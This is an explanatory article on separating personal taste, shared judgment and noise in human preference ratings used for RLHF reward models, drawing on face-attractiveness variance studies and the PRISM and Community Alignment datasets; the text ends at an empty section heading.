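# Separating personal taste from shared quality judgments when profiling individual raters

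## What a rater's choice contains: shared judgment, personal taste and noise

A rater is anyone whose ratings or choices a researcher records and models. Profiling a rater means working out from those ratings or choices what that person in particular likes. Developers of language models pool many people's choices to train a model toward answers that people in general prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use one person's choices to adapt a chatbot to that person, who is then both a rater and the chatbot's user. Adapting to one person is harder because nearly everybody else would have made many of the same choices.

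Suppose a rater asks a chatbot why her bread dough has not risen. Answer A lists five possible causes, most likely first, with a way to check each. Answer B blames old yeast in two friendly sentences. She picks A. Perhaps most people would, because A would help more bakers; that part of her preference is shared judgment. Perhaps she also likes lists more than most people do, which is personal taste. Or perhaps she saw little difference between the answers and would pick B if she saw the same pair next week. Variation that does not recur when the same rater judges the same thing again is noise. These three influences can favor different answers. For example, she may prefer short answers but have picked A because five causes are more useful to her than one.

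A good deal of a rater's choice is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), while random choices would match about half the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The exact figures deserve little weight with only ten participants, but the overall rate is what we would expect if a rater picked her favourite of two answers four times in five, independently each time, since she would then agree with herself with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

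Raters sometimes give the same exchange very different scores. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had scored an identical exchange more than once in PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations rated by people in many countries. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as different failures, because there is nothing to prefer in a greeting, while the question about West raises real considerations that the rater probably weighed differently each time. Both are noise to anyone trying to predict a rater's next choice. Conversely, a quirk in how a rater understands the instructions can look just like taste because it recurs.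 For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will apply that reading every time.

### From choices to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. A reward model is trained on a collection of these pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$ meant to predict how much people will like the response.

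What connects scores to choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer fits the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

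The Bradley–Terry formula includes noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by taking the difference between two fixed scores and adding a random disturbance from a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. The rater picks A whenever the sum is positive. The size of a score difference is therefore relative to the noise, and a difference of 0.3 is small because the disturbance is typically several times larger.

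The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that readers should not treat a raw score as an absolute amount of liking. They should check the model's predictions instead. The most common check is held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly. A prediction is correct when the rater picked the response with the higher score.

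### The population model

Most reward models are fitted to everybody's choices without any information about who made them. A model fitted this way to a whole group of raters is called a population model, and it behaves like a single rater with average opinions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model estimates the probability that each person would prefer A to B, averaged over the group.

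An average preference does not show whether raters differ in taste or choose noisily. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question on which 51% of the audience prefer the first answer and 49% the second. If these are firm tastes, a system that always gives the first answer displeases the same 49% of users every time, while one that knew each user's taste could please everyone. If instead nobody has a firm taste and each person picks the first answer with probability 51% on any given day, knowing the user would not help. The population model gives the same score difference between the two answers in both cases, about 0.04.

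Their general argument uses $z_u$, the probability that user $u$ prefers A. A system that must choose one answer for everybody can give users the answer they prefer at a rate of at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[z_u],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_u])$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users. A system that knows the user can achieve $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_u,\, 1-z_u)]$, which is never lower. The two rates are equal when every user leans the same way, even if some lean more strongly than others, so knowing the user helps only on pairs where some users lean against the majority.

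### The personal deviation

It is natural, then, to describe a rater by her distance from the population model. For rater $u$,

$$r_u(x,y) = r_{\text{pop}}(x,y) + d_u(x,y).$$

The first term is the population's score. The second, $d_u$, is the personal deviation, the part of the rater's scores that differs from the population model and recurs in new choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) build a reward model with this structure in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Each user has a set of weights on a few shared scoring directions, and each set is the sum of a population term and a deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves the population model, so comparing the two versions measures what the deviations contribute. On two real datasets, they contributed nothing reliable.

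A deviation has to recur in new choices to count as personal taste, because a deviation fitted to a dozen choices will also reflect the noise in those choices. Statisticians reduce this error with shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for a rater with little data toward the population average.

In the bread dough example, suppose the population model scores A above B by 1.0, so a typical rater picks A 73% of the time. Our rater likes short answers a little more than most people do, which shifts the difference by −0.3. Her difference is then 0.7, and she picks A 67% of the time. A second rater likes short answers much more, with a shift of −1.5. His difference is −0.5, so he picks A only 38% of the time and the best prediction for him is B. The table also includes a closer pair, for which the population model scores A above B by just 0.1.

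| Population's score difference (A minus B) | Rater's deviation | Rater's own difference | Chance of picking A | Population model correct | Personal model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 45% | 45% | 55% |

A deviation of −0.3 is real, but it doesn't help predict the rater's choice on the first pair, where both models predict A and are correct 67% of the time. It starts to matter on pairs where the population is almost evenly split. The rater's own choices are also close to random on those pairs, so even perfect knowledge of her taste raises accuracy only from 45% to 55%. Knowing the deviation of −1.5 raises accuracy from 38% to 62%.

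Small deviations also take many choices to detect. On pairs like this one, it takes about 200 choices for the gap between a rater who picks A 67% of the time and one who picks it 73% of the time to reach two standard errors. For the man at 38%, six or seven choices are enough. Real histories are short, and the typical participant in PRISM held six conversations.

Small deviations can still be real, and a measure that uses predicted probabilities or ratings, not just the predicted pick, can detect them. For example, in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM ratings and found that giving each participant individual weights on features such as length slightly reduced the error in predicted ratings but did not improve the predicted ordering of the responses.

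### An accurate profile with nothing personal in it

Many systems store what they infer about a user's preferences as a profile written in ordinary language. Suppose a language model reads a user's past choices and writes "prefers clear, accurate answers", and this profile correctly predicts seven of ten new choices. If the population model, which uses no data about this user, predicts the same seven, then the profile is 70% accurate but its gain over the population model is zero.

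The quantity of interest is the gain over the population model:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}(\text{population} + \text{personal}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{population}),$$

with both accuracies taken on the same held-out choices. It matters that the profile and the population model got the same seven right. Had each got seven right but missed different ones, the profile might hold information that the population model lacks, and a combination of the two might do better than either. This is why the first term has the personal part added to the population model and not standing alone. With ten choices, of course, one lucky hit moves the result by ten points, so a serious test needs many users or many choices.

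A profile saying that a rater values helpful, accurate and clear answers would be true of almost anybody. PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues report averages of 89.6 for helpful and relevant, 88.7 for factual and informative, and 86.8 for well written and coherent. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54.2 and varied much more between people, so a statement about values could help distinguish one rater from another. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted the preferences behind a large body of choices into 21 categories. Clarity appeared in 48.22% of the data and accuracy in 28.53%.

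The gain from a personal model also depends on how good the population model is. Chen and colleagues started with a simple pooled model that ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then added a dozen kinds of personal information, including stated priorities, demographics and the participant's other ratings, and the largest improvement was 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model that also used no personal information improved on the simple one by 1.11 points. When a researcher compares an elaborate personal model with a crude population model, the gain can therefore come from better modelling of what everybody likes.

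### Deviation from whom?

A rater's deviation is defined only relative to a particular population. Consider a rater whose own scores favour a long answer over a short one by 0.5. If the population favours the long answer by 1.0 on average, her deviation is −0.5, and her profile would record a preference for brevity. If the population is indifferent on average, the same choices give her a deviation of +0.5, and her profile would record a preference for detail.

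Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing human disagreement, that a claim about preferences needs to specify the group of people it describes. For a population model, that group is the raters who supplied the choices. Barreto and colleagues note that the average is a good guide only if those raters resemble the people the system will serve, and often nobody knows whether they do. A taste that looks like an individual quirk compared with a worldwide average may be ordinary in the rater's own country. It is still her taste and may help predict her choices, but it does not distinguish her from other people there.

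### Shared does not mean correct

Shared judgment is whatever most raters have in common, including their common mistakes. The formula therefore does not justify reading the population model as a measure of quality, or a rater's deviation from it as mere taste.

Response length is often suspected of biasing raters. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that among answers to the same prompt, responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after controlling for which model wrote them. Participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. Longer answers may really contain more facts, and nobody independently checked the responses for accuracy, so these results don't prove that raters made an error. The preference for length also doesn't appear in every dataset. In Community Alignment, another large collection of preference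 pairs, Eldagla and colleagues found that picking the answer with more words matched the rater's choice 50.8% of the time, hardly better than chance.

Flattery is a clearer case in principle, since an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is wrong no matter who likes it. The evidence that human raters favour it is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that human raters systematically reward sycophantic answers, which tell users what they already believe. But in the comparisons in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people favoured the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges favoured it 75 to 85% of the time.

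A rater's deviation from the shared judgment can also be right or wrong. If a professional baker rejects answer A because the cause it gives as "likeliest" is wrong, and most raters cannot tell, her correct judgment appears in the data as a personal deviation. Separating the shared part of choices from the personal part shows who holds a preference, but judging whether that preference is good requires evidence from outside the choices, such as a fact-check.

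### Two tests for a personal part

Any model or profile meant to capture an individual should be tested for whether its personal part improves held-out prediction over the population model, and whether another person's part would improve it just as much.

A user's own model can beat the population model without beating a stranger's, and it can beat a stranger's without beating the population model. Eldagla and colleagues score each user's held-out pairs with three models: a direction fitted to the whole population, one fitted to that user, and one fitted to a different user picked at random. If the population model gets 65% and the user's own model and the stranger's both get 68%, the three-point gain comes from better prediction of people in general and reflects nothing specific to this user. If the population model and the user's own model both get 65% and the stranger's gets 60%, the five-point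 gap shows that the models differ between people in ways that affect prediction. But the gap arises entirely because the stranger's model does worse than the population model, so a developer who used only the population model would have predicted this user's choices just as well.

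## Face ratings: measuring how much of a judgment is private

The two tests above compare how well different models predict a rater's choices. Psychologists who study beauty use a more direct method, which divides the variation in people's ratings into a shared part, a private part and noise. When Hönekopp (2006) used this method in *Once More*, most researchers described judgments of facial attractiveness as largely shared, citing the close match between different groups' average ratings. Hönekopp pointed out that averages can match this well even when individuals have very different tastes, and he ran three experiments to measure how much those tastes differ.

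### The parts of a rating

Suppose a group of people rate the same photographs of faces for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, and rate them all again a week later. The rating that rater $r$ gives to item $i$ on occasion $t$ is a sum of five terms:

$$Y_{rit} = \mu + I_i + R_r + (IR)_{ri} + e_{rit}.$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of all the ratings. The item effect $I_i$ is how far the group's average for face $i$ lies above or below the grand mean, so it represents shared judgment. The rater effect $R_r$ is how far rater $r$'s average lies above or below the grand mean, which may be only a habit in how she uses the scale. The rater-by-item interaction $(IR)_{ri}$ is her particular liking for face $i$ after allowing for the face's general appeal and her general generosity, so it represents private taste. The error $e_{rit}$ is noise.

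For example, suppose the grand mean is 4 and people generally rate a certain face one point higher. A strict rater, who gives half a point less than others on average, likes this face one point more than her strictness and its general appeal would suggest. The four terms other than noise add up to 4 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. If she rates the face 6 in the first week and 5 in the second, the noise was +0.5 and then −0.5.

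The grand mean plus the item effect corresponds to the population model's score, and the interaction corresponds to the personal deviation. But each interaction is specific to one rater and one photograph. The interactions measure how much private taste there is but don't identify what a rater likes, so they can't predict what she will think of a new face.

Variance-component analysis estimates the variance of each term. Hönekopp took it from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that studies how far a result applies to other raters, items and occasions. The analysis requires a crossed design, in which many raters judge the same items. If every rater saw different faces, a high rating could come from an attractive face or a generous rater, and we could not tell which from the data.

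Each rater must also judge each item at least twice. With one rating per face, every combination of rater and face supplies a single number that contains one interaction and one error, and we can estimate only their combined variance. A rater who gives 7 to a face that everyone else gives 4 may love it or may have pressed the wrong key. A second rating solves this, because the other terms are the same both times and subtraction removes them:

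$$Y_{ri1} - Y_{ri2} = e_{ri1} - e_{ri2}.$$

The variance of this difference is twice the variance of the noise. Halving it gives the noise variance, and taking that away from the combined figure leaves private taste. (PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations, does not meet these conditions, because participants mostly rated answers to their own prompts, and rated them once.)

The subtraction assumes that the noise on the two occasions is independent. If a rater remembers her first rating and repeats it, noise will look like taste. Hönekopp left a week between sessions, which should reduce this problem. His full analysis also included terms for changes between sessions, which accounted for less than 4% of the variance in each experiment.

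### Two indices of private taste

Hönekopp summarised the variances in what he called a beholder index, the private share of whatever is stable over time. He defined two versions, because it is unclear whether the rater effect counts as taste:

$$b_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{IR}}{\sigma^2_{IR} + \sigma^2_{I}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{IR} + \sigma^2_{R}}{\sigma^2_{IR} + \sigma^2_{R} + \sigma^2_{I}}.$$

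Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the term in its subscript. The first index excludes differences in raters' averages as meaningless, while the second counts them as private taste. Neither index includes noise. An example with invented variances shows how the indices work.

| Term | Interpretation | Invented variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Shared judgment | 0.60 |
| Rater by item | Private taste | 0.40 |
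| Rater | Scale habit, or general liking | 0.20 |
| Error | Noise | 0.30 |

With these numbers, $b_1 = 0.40/1.00 = 0.40$ and $b_2 = 0.60/1.20 = 0.50$. If the raters had judged each face only once, the analyst could estimate only the sum of private taste and noise, 0.70. $b_1$ could then be anything from 0, if all of that were noise, to 0.54, if all of it were private taste.

In his third experiment, Hönekopp examined whether the rater effect is a matter of taste by recording how long people looked at each face before rating it. They looked longer at attractive faces, and people who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look longer. The second relationship was weak. Its correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.31 depending on the sex of the rater and of the face, and one of the four fell just short of statistical significance. He concluded that generous raters do, to some extent, like the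 faces more. This hardly matters for preference pairs, which depend only on the differences between a rater's scores, so the first index is the closer analogue of a personal deviation.

### How much is private

In Hönekopp's first experiment, raters recruited mostly around the university in Münster rated 77 black-and-white photographs of Caucasian faces. For the second, he chose faces and raters as varied as possible, with Asian, Black and Caucasian people in both groups. In the third, 100 students rated 54 Caucasian faces.

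*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied the same procedure to abstract paintings. Ninety-five women rated 100 paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. About half of the women followed their own taste. The table gives the results alongside Hönekopp's as percentages of the total variance, leaving out the small session terms.

| Study and images | Shared | Private | Rater | Noise | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
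|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, experiment 1: faces | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Hönekopp, experiment 2: varied faces and raters | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 21.9% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Hönekopp, experiment 3: faces | 32.9% | 25.8% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Leder and colleagues: faces | 44.7% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Leder and colleagues: abstract paintings | 15.9% | 46.5% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 0.74 | 0.79 |

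Private taste accounts for roughly half of the stable variation in judgments of faces and about three quarters in judgments of abstract paintings. Neither paper gives confidence intervals for the indices, so the differences among the four face studies deserve little weight. The gap between faces and paintings is much larger, and both figures come from ratings by the same women.

The analysis counts a preference as private even when a group of raters shares it, because a preference held by only part of the sample goes into the interaction rather than the item effect. In Hönekopp's second experiment, for example, raters of the same race gave faces an average of 3.5, while other raters gave them 3.3.

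The interaction can also appear when raters judge what other people like rather than what they like themselves. Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate each image as people in general would. The first index fell only from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces and from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings. So these women still disagreed persistently, either because they held different beliefs about other people's taste or because they could not put their own aside. The choices of a rater who tries to judge an answer's quality on everyone's behalf may similarly reflect her own taste or her beliefs about others.

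Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) reported a similar-looking figure in *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*. They mainly wanted to know where private taste comes from. They had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of non-identical twins rate 200 faces, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Using 60 faces that participants rated twice, they attributed 48% of the variation in preferences to common taste and 52% to individual taste.

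This 52% is not directly comparable with Hönekopp's figures, because Germine and colleagues used squared correlations. In the invented example, two different raters' scores for the same faces correlate at 0.60/1.30 = 0.46, and one rater's two sets of scores correlate at 1.00/1.30 = 0.77. Dividing the first by the second gives a shared part of 60%, which agrees with $b_1 = 0.40$. Squaring both correlations before dividing lowers the shared part to 36%, so the same raters' taste appears to be 64% private. By the same arithmetic, a private share of 52% on the squared measure corresponds to about 31% on Hönekopp's, assuming that all pairs of raters agree about equally well. That would be close to the 36% that Leder and colleagues found for faces.

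Agreement also differs among other kinds of image. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, natural landscapes, architecture and artworks. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (2019) lists agreement scores for still images: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Each score is the typical correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. It is not a share of variance, and noisy ratings would lower it just as private taste does. But Vessel and colleagues found that people were equally consistent in rating landscapes and exterior architecture, so noise does not explain why they agreed more about landscapes. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical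 Aesthetics, reports that tastes for faces, followed by landscapes, were also the most widely shared in a second task, where people pressed keys rapidly to keep images they liked on the screen.

### The share depends on the items

Hönekopp reanalysed his experiments after splitting the faces into two sets by average rating. One set contained the middle half, whose average ratings were similar, and the other contained the top and bottom quarters.

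| Faces (averages over the three experiments) | Shared variance | Private variance | $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| All faces | 0.68 | 0.66 | about 0.50 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Private taste varied by about the same amount in the middle and extreme sets, but the shared variance grew almost tenfold from the middle set to the extreme set, and this alone cut the private share from 84% to 35%. The private share therefore depends on the items as much as on the raters. Raters who compare only polished answers from similar chatbots will look highly personal in their choices, but the same raters will seem to agree about nearly everything if half the answers are broken.

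Hönekopp still considered "about half" a fair answer for faces, because his photographs covered a natural range of attractiveness among people of roughly the same age. The natural range for chatbot answers is less obvious. A developer comparing two datasets would do better to report the variances than the ratio alone.

How much of a judgment is private also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Psychologists at Princeton University found almost no agreement about the beauty of a set of computer-generated 3-D objects, but very high agreement about how dangerous the same objects looked. We should expect the same of chatbot answers, since raters may agree far more about which answers are factual than about which are pleasant.

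### Why averages agree when people don't

The researchers whom Hönekopp criticised relied on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how well a group's average ratings would correlate with those of another group of the same size. If any two raters' scores correlate at $\rho$ on average, and raters spread their scores equally widely, then for $k$ raters

$$\alpha = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

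In Hönekopp's example, the scores of 80 raters correlate at only 0.10, which gives an alpha of 0.90. Real data show the same pattern. In the study by Leder and colleagues, any two women's ratings of the abstract paintings correlated at about 0.2, yet alpha was 0.92.

Averaging produces this result because private tastes differ between people and cancel out. In the invented example, private taste and noise together contribute 0.70 to the variance of one person's scores, excluding her rater effect. In an average over 50 people, they contribute 0.70/50 = 0.014, while the shared part stays at 0.60. The average is almost entirely shared judgment, with an alpha of 0.98, even though 40% of each person's stable variation is private.

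Similarly, two population models, each trained on a different large group of raters, may produce nearly identical scores even if individuals' ratings differ widely from those scores.

Low agreement between individuals does not prove that taste is private, either. Hönekopp imagines raters whose ratings correlate at 0.40 with one another's and with their own a week later. They agree with other people as well as they agree with themselves, so all of their stable taste is shared and the rest of the variation in their ratings is noise. In his first experiment, the figures were about 0.40 and 0.74, so much of the raters' stable taste could be private.

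An average can also hide how much people disagree about a particular item. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) illustrates this with eight everyday images, all with average beauty ratings of about 3.5 to 4 out of 7. For four of them, including a bull terrier and a plate of tacos, the standard deviation across raters was 2 or more, and ratings tended to bunch at the high and low ends. For the other four, including a farm and a bookshop, it was between 1.3 and 1.6, with most ratings near the middle. Knowing who the rater is would probably help much more in predicting a rating of the bull terrier than one of the farm.

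### Checking the method, and how much data it needs

The Princeton psychologists tested variance-component analysis on images for which they already knew roughly what result to expect. Separate groups of 40 to 44 people rated the beauty of 50 faces, 50 of the 3-D objects or 50 patterns of randomly coloured squares. Each person rated each image twice.

| Images | Same rater, two ratings (correlation) | Two different raters (correlation) | Expected result |
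|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | Shared and private taste |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.003 | Private taste only |
| Random patterns | 0.067 | −0.002 | Almost no stable taste for particular images |

The analysis passed, finding a sizeable shared part for faces, nearly none for objects or patterns, and substantial private taste for faces and objects. For the patterns, the only large stable term was the rater effect. People who could not reproduce their own ratings of individual patterns still differed in how high they rated patterns overall. This is evidence against treating every rater effect as taste, and it suggests that Hönekopp's second index can be high even when raters have no repeatable preferences between items.

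The researchers then simulated 356,400 datasets, varying the number of raters, the number of items and the level of agreement, to find out how much data the method needs. About 60 raters and 30 items gave reasonably precise estimates. Adding raters did not make up for having very few items. For example, 100 raters judging 10 items gave no more precise an estimate of how consistent people's ratings were than 20 raters judging 20 items. The simulations used two ratings per item on a 9-point scale, so these thresholds are a rough guide for other kinds of data.

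Two ratings per item are the minimum, and they leave considerable uncertainty. In a further study, 19 people rated the beauty of 66 faces ten times each. When the researchers used only two of the ten rounds, the first index ranged from 0.39 to 0.62, depending on which two they picked. The estimates stabilized after about six rounds. All three of Hönekopp's values lie inside the two-round range, which is another reason not to give much weight to the differences between his experiments.

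Few people would read and rate the same 30 chatbot answers six times, and those who did would soon remember their earlier ratings. A developer can instead have each person rate a smaller set of shared items twice, but should then report the private share as a range rather than a single figure.

### From faces to language data

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this kind of analysis over to annotation, the work of labelling text or images so that a model can learn from the labels. In their basic model, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

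$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, and the other three terms are errors. The error $\beta_j$ comes from the item, as when an ambiguous claim misleads every annotator in the same way. The error $\rho_i$ is an annotator's persistent tendency, which may reflect her expertise or a bias. The last term is situational noise, such as the effect of tiredness or distraction.

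When the items being labeled have a correct answer, the item effect from face ratings splits into two terms, the truth and a mistake about it that all the annotators share. Repeated labels from the same annotators cannot separate the two, because both stay the same across annotators and occasions, so a researcher again needs outside evidence such as a fact-check. This problem did not arise in Hönekopp's work on faces, because there was no correct answer to compare the average rating with.

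The basic model also treats all disagreement as error. For subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech, Chew and colleagues extend it so that the true label can differ between annotators. A persistent disagreement about an item can then reflect a real difference between people, much like the rater-by-item interaction for faces. They tested the framework on a dataset in which several annotators judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another, and found evidence that item difficulty, annotator tendencies and situational noise all affected the labels.

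They also propose a way to check whether a labelling task behaves as if there were one truth for everybody or a separate one for each annotator. A developer can reasonably combine everyone's labels to reduce error if there is one truth, but if there are many, doing so throws away the differences that a personal model needs to learn.

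## PRISM and Community Alignment: what the datasets can show about individuals

PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets that record who made each judgment of a chatbot's answers, with enough judgments per person to look for individual taste. In PRISM, raters mostly judged answers that nobody else saw. In Community Alignment, many raters chose between the same answers, but a single choice from each rater mixes taste with noise.

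### PRISM: people rate answers to their own questions

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. All of them completed a survey about their background and what they value in a chatbot, and 1,396 then held conversations. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic that reflected the person's values, and two on a topic that was controversial where they lived.

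In each PRISM conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, and up to four language models, picked at random from 21, answered it. The participant was given no criteria for a good answer and rated each one by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two answers from that model.

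PRISM contains 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations, or about 49 per person. But many of these scores carry little information about taste. After the first turn, participants rated two similar answers from a model they already liked, so the average score rose and the gap between scores shrank. The opening turns offer the most contrast, but they supply only about 21 scores per person.

We can divide a PRISM score into parts much as Hönekopp divided a face rating. For rater $r$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$,

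$$Y_{rxy} = \mu + R_r + P_x + S_y + D_{ry} + e_{ry}.$$

The overall average $\mu$, the rater effect $R_r$ and the noise $e_{ry}$ are as before, and $P_x$ is how well models in general answered that prompt. $S_y$ is the shared judgment of this answer compared with others to the same prompt, and $D_{ry}$ is the rater's personal liking for it. Subtracting one rater's scores for two answers to the same prompt removes $\mu$, $R_r$ and $P_x$. It leaves shared judgment, taste and noise mixed together, because usually nobody else rated those two answers. With faces, a single rating from each person is at least enough to estimate the shared part.

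A population model can partly fill this gap by learning from other people's scores for similar answers, but anything it misses stays in the remainder with taste and noise. Kirk and colleagues tried a simple version, predicting opening-turn scores from seven features of the text. Other things being equal, answers with a refusal phrase scored 9 points lower and answers with a numbered or bulleted list scored 7 points higher. Together, the seven features explained just under 6% of the variance in scores. The other 94% includes the effects of answer content, prompt difficulty, raters' scale habits and noise, as well as personal taste.

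The same caution applies to a result about whole models. In the US sample, even the most popular model received the top score in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one model to satisfy everyone. They may well be right, but a model can also miss the top score because it answered one person's question badly and another's well, or because the rater saw little difference between the answers.

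### Taste and topic arrive together

Suppose one participant asks for recipes and gives high scores to answers with lists, while another asks about grief and gives low scores to answers with lists. They may differ in taste, or they may both like lists for recipes and dislike them for grief, in which case each would have given the other's answers the same scores. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't solve this problem, because the topic can change which kind of answer people prefer.

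More conversations per person on each topic would help, but PRISM has very few. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that, for most topics, nearly every conversation came from a different participant. Even for managing relationships, the topic people returned to most, the average was 1.3 conversations per participant. We therefore rarely see how the same person judges several conversations on the same topic.

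Topic also affects which models do well. Zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those about any topic the participant chose, while claude-2 showed the opposite. Asking everyone for the same mix of conversation types reduces this problem, but participants still chose their own questions within each type.

Participants' age, gender, religion and similar characteristics, together with the type of conversation, explained on average only 3% of the variance in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic. Different groups therefore asked about broadly similar things, which is reassuring when comparing groups but less helpful when profiling an individual, who has only six conversations.

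A population model that takes the prompt as input can learn that most people want lists in recipes, which removes some of the confounding. A few participants also happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people wrote prompts close to "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues report that participants' preferences still differed when the conversation was the same, so topic cannot explain all the differences between people, though noise could explain part of the rest.

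### Community Alignment: more choices, and shared prompts

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that avoids some of these problems. Its 3,603 raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn, a rater picks the best of four answers, and 44% of the choices include the rater's explanation. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and raters wrote others, along with every prompt after the first turn.

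| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged answers | 1,396 | 3,603 |
| Form of judgment | Score from 1 to 100 for each answer | Choice of one answer from four |
| Opening prompts | Written by the rater | Some supplied, some written by the rater |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons per person (median) | 19 | 67 |
| Language | 99% English | 66% of comparisons not in English |

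A comparison here is one turn in which a rater judged a set of answers. Choosing one of four answers yields three preference pairs, the chosen answer over each of the others, but doesn't show how the rater would order the three she rejected. PRISM scores give a full ordering, so the datasets differ less in information per person than in comparisons per person (67 to 19).

The shared prompts are more useful for our purposes because at least ten raters judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, a setup similar to the crossed design of the face studies. If most raters pick the same answer to a prompt, we can see their shared judgment directly instead of using a model to predict it from the text.

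When raters disagree about a shared prompt, we still need to know how much of the disagreement is taste. Take one prompt and record whether each rater picks answer A or one of the other three. Let $z_r$ be the probability that rater $r$ would pick A if she faced the same four answers again, and let $p$ be the average of $z_r$ over all raters. The variance of a single choice divides exactly into two parts:

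$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}_r(z_r) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[z_r(1-z_r)\big].$$

The first part is taste and the second is noise. If 60% of raters pick A, the left side is 0.24. As with the 51% majority that Barreto and colleagues imagined, that 0.24 could be all taste or all noise. Adding more raters makes the estimate of 0.24 more precise but doesn't help separate taste from noise.

Asking raters to make the same choice twice would separate taste from noise. Rater $r$ chooses the same way both times with probability $z_r^2 + (1-z_r)^2$, so if the average repeat rate is $c$, the noise is $(1-c)/2$. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68% of the time. If raters on this prompt did the same, noise would account for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.24, and taste for the remaining 0.08, or a third.

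### Answers too alike to disagree about

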